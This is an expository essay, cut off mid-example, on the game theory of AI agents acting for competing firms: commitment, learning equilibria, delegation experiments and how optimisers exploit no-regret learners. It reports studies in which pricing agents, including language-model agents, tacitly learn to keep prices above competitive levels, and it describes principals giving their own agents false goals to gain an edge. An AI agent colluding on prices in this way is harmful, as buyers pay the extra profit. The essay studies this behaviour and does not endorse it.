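# Commitment and Credibility Among AI Agents Deployed by Competing Principals

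## Social dilemmas played by agents that learn

Firms increasingly let software set prices, place bids and negotiate for them, and much of that software keeps learning after they deploy it. Economists call the owner, who collects the payoff, the *principal*, and the software that acts for the owner the *agent*. When principals compete, their agents adapt to one another in the market, so choosing an agent is itself a competitive move. The choice can work as a *commitment*, a restriction that a player puts on its own later behaviour before others act. Whether it does depends on how much of the choice rivals can see and whether they have reason to believe it.

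Pricing software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available in Germany in 2017, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes what happened when petrol stations adopted it. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent where every station had adopted the software, compared with markets where none had. Margins did not rise where only some stations had adopted it, according to the full study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). Once all the stations in a market had the software, they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which leaves little time to profit from undercutting. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not know which stations had bought the software. They inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station priced, such as how many times a day it changed its price.

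In experiments, learning software can come to charge more than the competitive price without being told to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that used Q-learning, an older method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran a similar market with language models. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds and were told to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion of collusion. Prices again settled above the competitive level, and the result held with GPT-5.2.

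Whether language model agents keep prices high depends on how their owner sets them up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents which read the raw price history and post a price every round can keep prices high when they face copies of themselves. When agents instead read a summary and issue a probability distribution over prices every 25 rounds, their prices drift down towards cost.

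### Two games

If each of the two stations chooses only between a high price and a low one, four payoffs describe their problem. Each station earns $R$ if both price high and $P$ if both price low. If one undercuts the other, the undercutter earns $T$ and the other station earns $S$. When $T > R > P > S$, the game is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry recounts. In the table, the first number in each cell is the row player's profit.

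| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Price high | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Price low | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A station that prices low earns 3 instead of 2 if its rival prices high, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival prices low. Pricing low is therefore a *dominant strategy*, an action that does better whatever the other player does. Both stations price low and earn 1 each, although they would earn 2 each if both priced high. This outcome is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing its own action alone. The game is a *social dilemma* because both players could gain from cooperating, but each is tempted not to.

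Cooperation here means cooperation among the players, which may harm people outside the game. For example, two sellers who both keep prices high take their extra profit from buyers.

The game of *chicken* swaps the two worst payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so that $T > R > S > P$. For example, two firms are bargaining over how to divide a market, and the deal collapses if neither gives way.

| | Rival yields | Rival holds firm |
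|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Hold firm | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither firm has a dominant strategy now. Each does best by holding firm if its rival yields and by yielding if its rival holds firm. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one favouring each firm. In a third, both firms choose between holding firm and yielding with equal probability. Each then earns 2 on average, and the deal collapses a quarter of the time.

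So far the players have moved simultaneously. If one can commit first and the other responds as well as it can, the result is the *Stackelberg outcome*. Moving first helps a lot in chicken, where the first mover commits to holding firm, the other yields, and the payoffs are 4 and 1. It doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the second station prices low whatever the first has fixed, so the first does best to price low too, and both get 1. A *conditional commitment*, whose content depends on what the other side does, changes this. If a station can bind itself to match its rival's price, the rival is choosing between 2 (both high) and 1 (both low).

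### The base game and the learning game

Delegating play to learning agents creates a second game, among the principals. In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), Clifton and Riché call this the *learning game*, and they call the game that the agents play against each other, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the *base game*. The principals' moves in the learning game are learning algorithms, which they submit simultaneously before the agents start to interact.

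A learning algorithm has an exact meaning here. An agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a list of numbers $\theta_i$, the policy's parameters, fixes those probabilities. Let $H$ be the set of possible histories, where a history records the situations, actions and rewards so far, and let $\Theta_i$ be the set of possible parameters for agent $i$. A learning algorithm is a mapping

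$$\sigma_i : H \to \Theta_i .$$

A learning algorithm takes everything that has happened so far and returns the policy to use next. This definition arguably covers a language model whose weights stay fixed after deployment, if the notes it carries from round to round count as parameters. Some of the pricing agents that Bichler and colleagues tested keep such notes.

*Gradient learning* is one family of learning algorithms. The agent shifts its policy by small steps in whichever direction raises its payoff fastest at that moment. Let $x$ be the probability that the first station's agent prices high, and $y$ the same probability for its rival. In the version that Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, analyse, $x$ moves at a speed proportional to the slope of the station's expected profit,

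$$\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x} = -\big[(T-R)\,y + (P-S)(1-y)\big],$$

multiplied by a learning rate that the firm sets. Both $T-R$ and $P-S$ are positive in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the slope is always negative and the agent slides towards the low price at any learning rate. With the profits in the first table the slope is $-1$ everywhere. Letting the agents condition on earlier moves does not usually rescue them: pairs of selfish gradient learners in the repeated game typically end in mutual defection too. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports an exception, in which many learners play against a whole population and their learning rates differ.

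*No-regret learning* sets a standard that many different algorithms meet. Write $a_t$ for the agent's action in round $t$ and $b_t$ for the rival's. The agent's regret after $N$ rounds is

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{N} u(a, b_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{N} u(a_t, b_t),$$

the amount by which the best single action, chosen in hindsight and played throughout, would have beaten what the agent did. An algorithm is no-regret if this quantity, divided by $N$, ends up no greater than zero as $N$ grows. In the first table every high price adds exactly 1 to regret, so average regret equals the share of rounds in which the agent priced high, and a no-regret agent must all but stop doing so. With many possible prices the standard is looser and leaves room for some high-price outcomes, though Bichler and colleagues found few of them. They paired seven conventional learners in every combination and let each pair run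 for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairings that left out an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price; two UCB agents facing each other stayed near the price ceiling.

The formula for regret holds the rival's actions $b_t$ fixed, as though the rival would have done the same whatever the agent did. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, point out that regret-minimizing agents have no theory of mind and never set out to reward or punish anyone. The principal must do any thinking about how rivals will react.

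### Choosing which agent to deploy

A principal cares about the rewards that its agent collects over the whole interaction. Clifton and Riché measure them by the long-run average. If $R_i^t$ is the reward to player $i$ at time $t$, the value of a pair of learning algorithms to principal $i$ is

$$V_i(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = \liminf_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N} R_i^t\Big].$$

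The pair $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ is a *learning equilibrium* if, for every alternative $\sigma_1'$ and $\sigma_2'$ open to the principals,

$$V_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2) \le V_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) \quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2') \le V_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

Two principals' learning algorithms form a Nash equilibrium of the learning game when neither principal could do better by deploying a different algorithm while its rival's stays the same. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012) observe in *Robust Learning Equilibrium* that most research on learning in games looks for algorithms that converge to an equilibrium of the base game if everyone adopts them. This property is weaker because it doesn't guarantee that everyone would want to adopt those algorithms.

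In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a no-regret agent can earn its principal less than a cruder agent would. Suppose the rival station's agent copies whatever price its opponent set in the previous round. A no-regret agent facing it learns to price low, the copying agent follows, and the principal earns 1 a round. A crude agent that always prices high earns 2. The no-regret agent plays correctly by the standards of the base game, since it chooses the dominant strategy and its regret vanishes, but its principal should have deployed the crude agent.

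In chicken, the agent worth deploying can look even worse. An agent that never yields is bad at the base game, since against an equally stubborn rival it gets 0 in every round when it could have had 1. Against a no-regret learner it gets 4, because the learner finds that it does better by yielding. Two learners might settle on either equilibrium, which gives each an average of 2.5 if both are equally likely. A principal choosing between the stubborn agent and the learner therefore faces payoffs of 4, 2.5, 1 and 0, in the order that defines chicken, so the principals still face a game of chicken when they choose which agents to deploy.

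The idea that the learning algorithms themselves should be in equilibrium comes from Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004). *Efficient learning equilibrium* describes the choice of a learning algorithm as "a basic action we take in a game we play against other agent designers". Its requirement is stricter than the one above, because the agents begin without knowing the payoffs and no designer may gain from switching algorithms, whatever the payoffs turn out to be. It also limits the number of rounds the agents may take, and this limit grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the precision required. Within it, the agents must earn about what a Nash equilibrium would have given them, and deviating must no longer bring any gain.

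They proved that an efficient learning equilibrium exists when each agent can see the other's actions and payoffs, by constructing one. If each agent has $k$ actions, the two first play through all $k^2$ combinations on a fixed schedule, which reveals the payoff table. They then compute a Nash equilibrium of that table and play it. If either agent departs from the plan, the other punishes it, and this threat keeps both to the plan. When an agent can see its rival's actions but not its payoffs, such an equilibrium does not always exist.

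A learning equilibrium can be bad for every agent. For example, two agents that always price low, regardless of history, form a learning equilibrium in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Clifton and Riché therefore look for learning equilibria that also maximise some measure of total welfare, and they propose an algorithm called learning tit-for-tat as a candidate.

### What the principals get out of it

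Every agent so far has pursued exactly the payoffs in the table. Real agents may not pursue the objective their principal gave them, but for simplicity we continue to assume that they do, even when the principal has deliberately misstated that objective.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, a 2024 conference paper by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, shows where this assumption fits among the things that can go wrong. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront, but if both cars pick the same road, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. If a passenger wanted the view but the car optimises only for the motorway's speed and comfort, that is a failure of *alignment*. If a car cannot work out its best route, that is a failure of *capability*. There is a failure of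 *cooperation* when both cars correctly compute their best route and so both take the motorway, scoring 3 each for a total of 6, when splitting up would have given them 6 and 2 for a total of 8.

The paper gives each of these a scale from 0 to 1. Alignment, $IA^i$, falls with the distance between the principal's and the agent's preferences, once both are on a common scale. Individual capability is the share of the attainable payoff that an agent secures, given what the others do. The agents' collective capability, $CC$, records how far they get from the worst equilibrium towards the best total they could reach. (A fourth measure, collective alignment, captures how similar the agents' goals are to each other's.) Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of the four can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so a high score on one promises nothing about the rest. Their main theorem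 bounds the principals' loss, the gap between the best average payoff $\hat w_\star$ they could have had and the $\hat w$ they get:

$$\hat w_\star - \hat w \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m^i\,(1-IA^i) \;+\; r^*\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1-CC)(w_\star - w_0)\big] \;+\; \text{remainder}.$$

The sum is the loss from misalignment, weighted by the strength $\hat m^i$ of each principal's preferences. Here $n$ is the number of principals and $K$ is a constant. Inside the square brackets, $w_0 - w_\epsilon$ is the loss that the agents' individual mistakes can cause, and $(1-CC)(w_\star - w_0)$ is the loss from their failure to cooperate. The factor $r^*$ converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder appears when the agents' goals diverge and their payoffs also weight the principals differently than the principals' own payoffs do.

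If each principal gives its agent its true preferences and the agent pursues them, the first term is zero, but the loss can still be almost total. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with profits of 101, 100, 1 and 0 in place of 3, 2, 1 and 0, perfectly aligned and perfectly capable agents end at 1 each when 100 each was available, a loss of 99 on a scale from 0 to 101. Sourbut and colleagues prove more generally that in a two-player game with a single equilibrium, the loss as a fraction of the scale can be arbitrarily close to 1. In their simulations of small random games, with about ten outcomes each, the principals' welfare rose with all four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. They attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games.

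Their model takes the agents' ability to cooperate as given and leaves out how principals respond to each other's choice of agent. In the learning game, the principals compete entirely through those responses, and $CC$ depends on which agents they send.

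## How handing a decision to an agent can bind its owner

An agent can be useful to its owner because the owner can't easily recall it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) makes this argument about human agents. In its example, a house is worth 20,000 dollars to the buyer, and the seller would accept 16,000 rather than lose the sale. Both would prefer any price in between to no deal, and each knows that the other would give way if pressed, so nothing settles the price. Suppose the buyer is an agent for a company whose board has authorised at most 16,000 dollars and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, he can only accept 16,000 dollars or keep the house, so he accepts the money.

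The argument has four premises:

1. The agent follows its instructions.
2. The owner cannot change them in time.
3. The rival knows the instructions, and knows that they are fixed.
4. The rival responds by doing what is then best for itself.

If the agent can depart from its instructions, the seller will treat the limit as an opening bid and bargain with the agent. An owner can avoid this by choosing an agent with its own reasons to stand firm. In Schelling's example, a car insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

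If the board can change its agent's instructions, the seller holds out for 19,000 dollars, and the board raises the limit because the house is still worth 20,000 to the buyer's side. An owner who can override its software at any moment has the same problem. Involving a third party helps only if the seller can't easily reach it. Suppose the buyer bets a third party 5,000 dollars that he will not pay more than 16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him more than 21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and the third party will accept because it collects nothing if the house sells for 16,000.

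If the seller doesn't know about the limit, he goes on asking for 19,000, the agent goes on refusing, and the owner has given up its flexibility for nothing. (Economists disagree about whether a commitment that rivals cannot see is always worthless.)

The rival may also fail to respond. The seller, for example, may have already bound himself to 19,000, or he may be angry enough to keep the house out of spite. Even a sensible response may not help the agent's owner, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma the rival's best reply to any fixed price is to price low.

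### Predictability, reputation and repetition

A player can be predictable without being committed. A station that prices low in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to predict, but it would choose that price without any commitment. A country that threatens to fight if attacked may only be describing what it will want to do then. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents will not want to go through with it, so it needs something that binds it.

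Schelling counts reputation as one means of commitment. A player who stakes its reputation on a demand can still give way, but doing so would damage that reputation. This works only if outsiders can see both the original demand and the final terms, and if the player has other negotiations to protect. A union that bargains with many plants can therefore stake its reputation on a wage claim in a way that a firm with one plant and one union cannot.

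Repetition can sustain cooperation even when nobody is bound. In another of Schelling's examples, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they split the gift into many small payments, each can stop as soon as the other stops, and neither risks more than one payment.

When a petrol station's software matches every price cut at once, it can be hard to tell from outside whether the owner is bound by the software. The owner may be unable to change it quickly, or may be free to change it but find matching worthwhile because the station will compete with the same rival again tomorrow.

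### Promises and conditional commitments

Suppose one of the two stations in the Prisoner's Dilemma announces that it will price high. The promise is useless because the rival's dominant strategy is to price low, whether or not it believes the promise. Making the promise binding would hurt the station, which would earn 0 instead of the 1 it could earn by pricing low too.

A conditional commitment works better. If the station's agent will match whatever price the rival sets first, the rival does best to price high. Only the instruction to match a high price needs to be binding, because the station would otherwise want to undercut the rival and earn 3. If the rival prices low, the station will want to price low anyway. The station therefore needs a way to make a believable promise. Schelling compares this to a company's legal liability. No company wants to be sued, but one that could not be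 sued would find it hard to borrow.

In the game of chicken, a firm can get its rival to yield by binding its agent to both a promise and a threat. The agent promises to yield if the rival yields and threatens to hold firm if the rival holds firm. The rival then gets 3 by yielding and 0 by holding firm, so it yields. Both commitments have to be binding because the firm would rather do the opposite in each case. It would get 4 instead of 3 by holding firm against a rival that yields, and 1 instead of 0 by yielding to a rival that holds firm.

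### Managers who don't maximise profit

Owners can also commit a firm through the way they pay its manager. In the model of Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, two owners care only about profit. Each chooses a pay contract, and then the managers, who know each other's contracts, compete. Manager $i$ maximises

$$O_i = \alpha_i \pi_i + (1-\alpha_i) S_i ,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the firm's profit, $S_i$ is its sales revenue, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that the owner puts on profit. If each unit costs $c$ to make and sells at price $p$, and the firm sells $q_i$ units, this equals $(p-\alpha_i c)\,q_i$. A manager with $\alpha_i$ below 1 therefore behaves as if production were cheaper than it is, and competes more aggressively.

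First suppose that the managers choose quantities and the market sets the price, which economists call Cournot competition. Let the price be 100 minus total output, and let each unit cost 40. If both owners reward profit alone, each firm makes 20 units and earns 400. If one owner lowers $\alpha$ to 0.7, its manager makes 28 units. The rival's manager sees this coming and cuts back to 16. If both owners lower $\alpha$ to 0.7, each firm makes 24 units. The profits are:

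| | Rival rewards profit only | Rival also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| Reward profit only | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| Also reward sales | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gains by making its manager more aggressive, but both end up worse off when both do it. Buyers benefit because the price falls from 60 to 52. Owners who can choose any $\alpha$ also choose 0.7 in equilibrium. For a general price of $a-bQ$, where $Q$ is total output, each firm's profit falls from $(a-c)^2/9b$ to $2(a-c)^2/25b$, a loss of 28 percent.

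The result reverses when firms set prices for products that are similar but not identical. Suppose each firm sells 76 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and each unit costs 10. If both managers maximise profit, they charge 32 and each firm earns 968. In equilibrium, the owners choose an $\alpha$ of 1.3, which penalises sales, so their managers charge 34 and each firm earns 1,008. Sklivas (1987) also found that delegation makes quantity competition fiercer and price competition softer.

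The difference comes from how the rival's manager responds. Quantities are *strategic substitutes* here, so when one firm makes more, the other does best to make less. An aggressive manager therefore leads the rival to cut its output. Prices are *strategic complements*, so when one firm charges more, the other does best to charge more too. A soft manager therefore leads the rival to raise its price.

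This works only if the managers know each other's contracts. Fershtman and Judd argue that they would, because contracts stay in force long enough for managers to learn them and because each owner wants its own contract known. The rival's manager must also be free to respond. If an owner orders its manager to produce exactly 20 units, the other owner cannot influence that manager, and if both owners do this they are back at 400 each. Fershtman and Judd exclude such contracts because an owner that is unsure about demand or costs wants a manager who can adapt. Owners deploy learning agents for much the same reason, so rivals can influence those agents too. Owners gain less from influencing rivals' managers as the number of firms in the market grows, and with very many firms they reward profit alone.

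These contracts could only mix a firm's own profit and sales. Delegation can do more with less restricted contracts. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves that if such contracts are common knowledge, every Pareto-optimal outcome of a game can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game in which the players choose their delegates. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if it doesn't rest on threats that a player would abandon when the time came. The theorem shows what delegation can achieve, including unequal outcomes. In chicken, for example, it is Pareto-optimal for both firms to yield, but also for one to refuse and get 4 while the other yields and gets 1.

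Contracts can still work as commitments even if the owners can revise them for a while. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* analyses two quantity-setting firms whose owners can renegotiate with their managers until the contracts become common knowledge. The owners can then coordinate on any market equilibrium that gives them at least the profit they would have had without renegotiation. In the example above, each owner's profit would range from 288 to 450, the amount each would earn if they acted as a monopoly.

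### Commitments that depend on each other

Conditional commitments can be ambiguous or contradictory when both sides make them. If two agents are each instructed to match the other's action, they could both cooperate or both defect, and their instructions don't determine which. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) gives an example of commitments that can't both be kept. Two shops each advertise a television for 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor by 50, so no pair of prices fits both advertisements.

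Their solution makes each player's commitment depend on the other's commitment instead of the other's action. A *commitment device* is a rule that specifies one action for each device the opponent might choose. Programs that read each other's code before acting would be one example.

In one of their examples, a divorcing couple faces a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Each can also act in person, choosing either to cooperate or to be aggressive. With the payoffs from the petrol stations, a flexible lawyer earns a spouse 2 against another flexible lawyer, 3 against a spouse who cooperates in person, and 1 against a tough lawyer or a spouse who is aggressive in person. No other choice earns more in any of these cases, so both spouses can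 hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate, even though the game is played only once.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a general result for two-player games. They construct a single set of devices whose equilibria achieve every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. The commitments are voluntary, because either player can decline to use a device and play the original game instead.

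Their construction also covers cases where the players need to take turns but play only once. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. A firm earns 10 if it enters alone, 1 if both enter, and 0 if it stays out. They would each average 5 if they tossed a fair coin to decide which one enters. To arrange this, each firm's device contains a plan ("toss a coin for who enters"), a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans are identical, the devices add the two random numbers, drop the whole-number part, and use the remainder to settle the toss. Neither firm can rig the toss, because the remainder is random as long as one of the numbers is. If the plans differ, both firms use their fallback, which is to enter. A firm that submits a different plan therefore earns at most 1.

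This result is weak because it permits so many outcomes. Both players must submit exactly the same plan, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this takes substantial coordination. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the commitment game. Their proof also covers only two players. With three or more, it matters which devices can see which others, and whether some players can coordinate in secret to punish another.

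### When both sides commit

Chicken is the hard case, because each firm would rather commit to refusing to yield than make a fair conditional offer. If both refuse, they get nothing. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by post, where an offer becomes binding when its author signs it. Both may sign before the other's letter arrives, which leaves them bound to incompatible demands. In the learning game, the principals submit their algorithms simultaneously, so neither can see the other's commitment before making its own.

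Suppose that each firm must decide whether to commit without knowing the other's choice, and that each averages 2.5 if neither commits. If the rival commits with probability $q$, committing earns $4(1-q)$ and holding back earns $q + 2.5(1-q)$. These are equal when $q = 0.6$, so in the symmetric equilibrium each firm commits 60 percent of the time. The deal then collapses in 36 percent of cases, and each firm averages 1.6, less than the 2.5 it would average if neither were able to commit.

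If the firms can also choose when to commit, each wants to go first. Researchers who study bargaining between AI systems call this a *commitment race*. Each side may commit before it has learned much about the other, and so make incompatible demands. A player may even gain by avoiding information. Schelling points out that someone known to be unreachable has an advantage, because the other side's commitment cannot deter them.

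The risk of a collision is itself a deterrent, as Schelling also noted, and it deters more when each side has more to lose. If each firm lost 10 when the deal collapsed, instead of ending up with 0, the same calculation gives $q = 0.12$, and the deal would collapse in only about 1.4 percent of cases. This is reassuring when both sides understand how much they could lose, but an agent that underestimated the loss would be less cautious.

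Another reply is that commitments are rarely absolute. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models bargainers who can back down from their demands if they accept a penalty, and how committed they are depends on what they demanded. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. When the penalty is very large, the model predicts a single division, the Kalai bargaining solution, which splits the gains in a fixed proportion. But the model also has equilibria with delay, and it is unclear whether newly deployed agents would count as familiar.

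Conditional devices are a third solution. Suppose a firm's agent yields to any agent with the same instructions and refuses to yield to all others. Two such agents yield to each other and earn 3 each. A rival whose agent never yields gets 0, so it does better to send the conditional agent too. This works if the rival can see the conditional agent before choosing its own. If the rival has already sent an agent that never yields, both firms get 0.

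Once two sides have made incompatible commitments, both would like to undo them. They may still fail, because different ways of backing out favour different sides.

### People who delegate to software

Several experiments have tested whether people cooperate more when software plays for them. They use the *collective-risk dilemma*, in which a group must collect enough money or risk losing what its members have left. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) put participants in groups of six and gave each participant 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player contributed 0, 2 or 4 units. If the group reached 120 units, the players kept what they had left. If not, they had a 90 percent chance of losing it all.

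Some participants chose one of five ready-made agents, which they knew only by letters. Three always gave a fixed amount. One gave only when the others had given enough in the previous round, and another gave only when they had not given too much. Other participants configured an agent of their own. Both groups made their choice before the game and could not change it.

| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
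|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents chosen from five | 15 | 87% |
| Agents configured by participants | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

This experiment is weak evidence that delegation helps. Four of the 12 human groups failed, compared with two of the 15 groups with ready-made agents, and chance could easily produce such a gap. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment. Payoffs varied more when agents played, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

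*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result from a larger experiment. The 460 participants, recruited online, played in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50 percent risk of loss if the group missed it. At that risk, a player who contributes a fair share of 20 to a successful group does no better on average than one who gives nothing to a group that fails. After the first game, participants learned they would play a second, and those with agents could reprogram them.

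When players could give 0, 2 or 4 per round, groups with agents contributed more but were no more likely to reach the target. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, groups with agents reached it about half the time, compared with 91 percent of groups without them. Terrucha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of precision, since people who play for themselves can make up a small shortfall in the last rounds.

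Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, interpret the benefits of delegation in such experiments as behavioural commitment, because the agent stops people from changing course when others disappoint them. If the agents bound anyone, they bound their owners, by keeping them from acting on later impulses. Schelling's argument is different because it depends on the other side giving way, as the seller did to the buyer. Nobody could give way to an agent in these experiments, because participants chose their agents without seeing anyone else's.

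People may also cooperate more just because they decide in advance, when they are calmer. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants behaved just as fairly when they stated beforehand what they would do in each situation, without any mention of an agent. This suggests that the software itself adds little, but it doesn't separate the effect of planning from the effect of commitment, because those participants also had to stick to their plans.

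The agents may also help by preventing mistakes. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) found in an evolutionary model that groups do better when agents carry out a somewhat flawed strategy perfectly than when players make mistakes as they go.

The results of the second game in the 2025 experiment are harder to explain by commitment. Participants whose groups had failed could have reprogrammed their agents to give less, but they raised their contributions. Among groups without agents, those that had failed tended to contribute less than those that had succeeded.

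## Regret-minimising agents, false goals and first movers

Schelling's argument depends on a rival who knows about the commitment and plays the best reply to it. A no-regret agent behaves roughly like this rival without any announcement. Against an opponent who keeps playing the same way, its average regret can vanish only if it ends up playing the best reply nearly all the time. An opponent can therefore lead it by behaving consistently for long enough.

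Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes how a standard algorithm, exponential weights, does this. After each round the agent works out what every action would have earned so far. If the total for action $a$ is $U_a$, the agent plays $a$ next with probability proportional to

$$(1+\epsilon)^{U_a/h},$$

where $h$ is the largest possible payoff and $\epsilon$ is a learning rate. Suppose this agent plays chicken against a firm that always holds firm. Each round adds 1 to the total for yielding and nothing to the total for holding firm. With $h=4$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the agent holds firm half the time at first, 8 percent of the time after 100 rounds, and less than 1 percent of the time after 200. From then on the stubborn firm collects almost 4 a round.

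Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that leading works in almost any two-player game. They call the player who faces the learner the *optimiser*. Its *Stackelberg value* $V$ is the most it could earn per round by publicly committing to one strategy, possibly a random one, if the other player then gave its best reply. Against any no-regret learner, the optimiser can secure an average as close to $V$ as it likes. It plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, with a small adjustment so that the learner strictly prefers the intended reply. Any other reply then adds at least a fixed amount to the learner's regret, so other replies must become rare. (The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.)

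The guarantee is weaker with several learners. The usual Stackelberg value assumes that the followers play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, which no-regret learners might not do. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimiser gets less than this value.

### Taking more than the Stackelberg value

Against some no-regret agents, the optimiser can earn even more than $V$. In this example, adapted from Deng and colleagues, the optimiser picks the row and its payoff is listed first.

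| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser earns 2 only if it plays Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner does better with Middle. No fixed strategy earns the optimiser more than 0 on average, so $V=0$.

Now suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the best total so far. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. At the halfway point the learner's totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Five rounds later the total for Left has fallen to 0 and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 a round, but Middle's total is so far behind that it catches up only at the very end. The optimiser earns 2 in about 495 rounds, an average of 0.99 over the 1,000 rounds.

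The learner has almost no regret, because it earned about 0 in total and no single action played throughout would have earned more. Exponential weights switches more gradually than this learner, but over enough rounds the optimiser can exploit it in the same way. The strategy works against any *mean-based* algorithm, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is clearly lower than another's.

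A stricter standard prevents it. An agent's *swap regret* is

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \big[u(\pi(a_t), b_t) - u(a_t, b_t)\big],$$

where $\pi$ can replace each action with a different one. The learner above has a large swap regret, because it would have earned about 495 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that if an agent's average swap regret vanishes, the optimiser cannot average more than $V$ in the long run. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse: for any algorithm without this property, there is some game in which an optimiser can beat $V$ by a lasting margin.

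If an agent has only two actions and has no regret, it also has no swap regret. So in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in chicken, the optimiser can get its Stackelberg value from any no-regret agent, but no more.

### Lying to one's own agent

A principal can also lead by giving its own no-regret agent a false goal. For example, an advertiser might enter what a click is worth to it into a platform's bidding software, which then bids in thousands of auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan ask whether the advertiser should enter the true value.

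In their *user meta-game*, each principal $i$ has true payoffs $s_i$ and declares $p_i$ to its agent. The agents then play $N$ rounds, each minimising regret according to the payoffs that its principal declared. The principal receives the average of its true payoffs,

$$U_i(s_i, p_1,\dots,p_n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} u_i(s_i, \mathbf{a}^t),$$

where $\mathbf{a}^t$ lists the agents' actions in round $t$. This is a learning game in which the algorithms are fixed and the moves are declarations. Kolumbus and Nisan call it *manipulation-free* if telling the truth is a Nash equilibrium. It usually isn't.

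The simplest case is a game in which one player has a dominant strategy. The following game has the same structure as their example.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

The row player always does better with Bottom. If both principals tell the truth, the row agent learns to play Bottom, the column agent learns to reply with Left, and each side earns 2. The row player would rather have the column agent play Right, but it learns to do that only if the row agent often plays Top.

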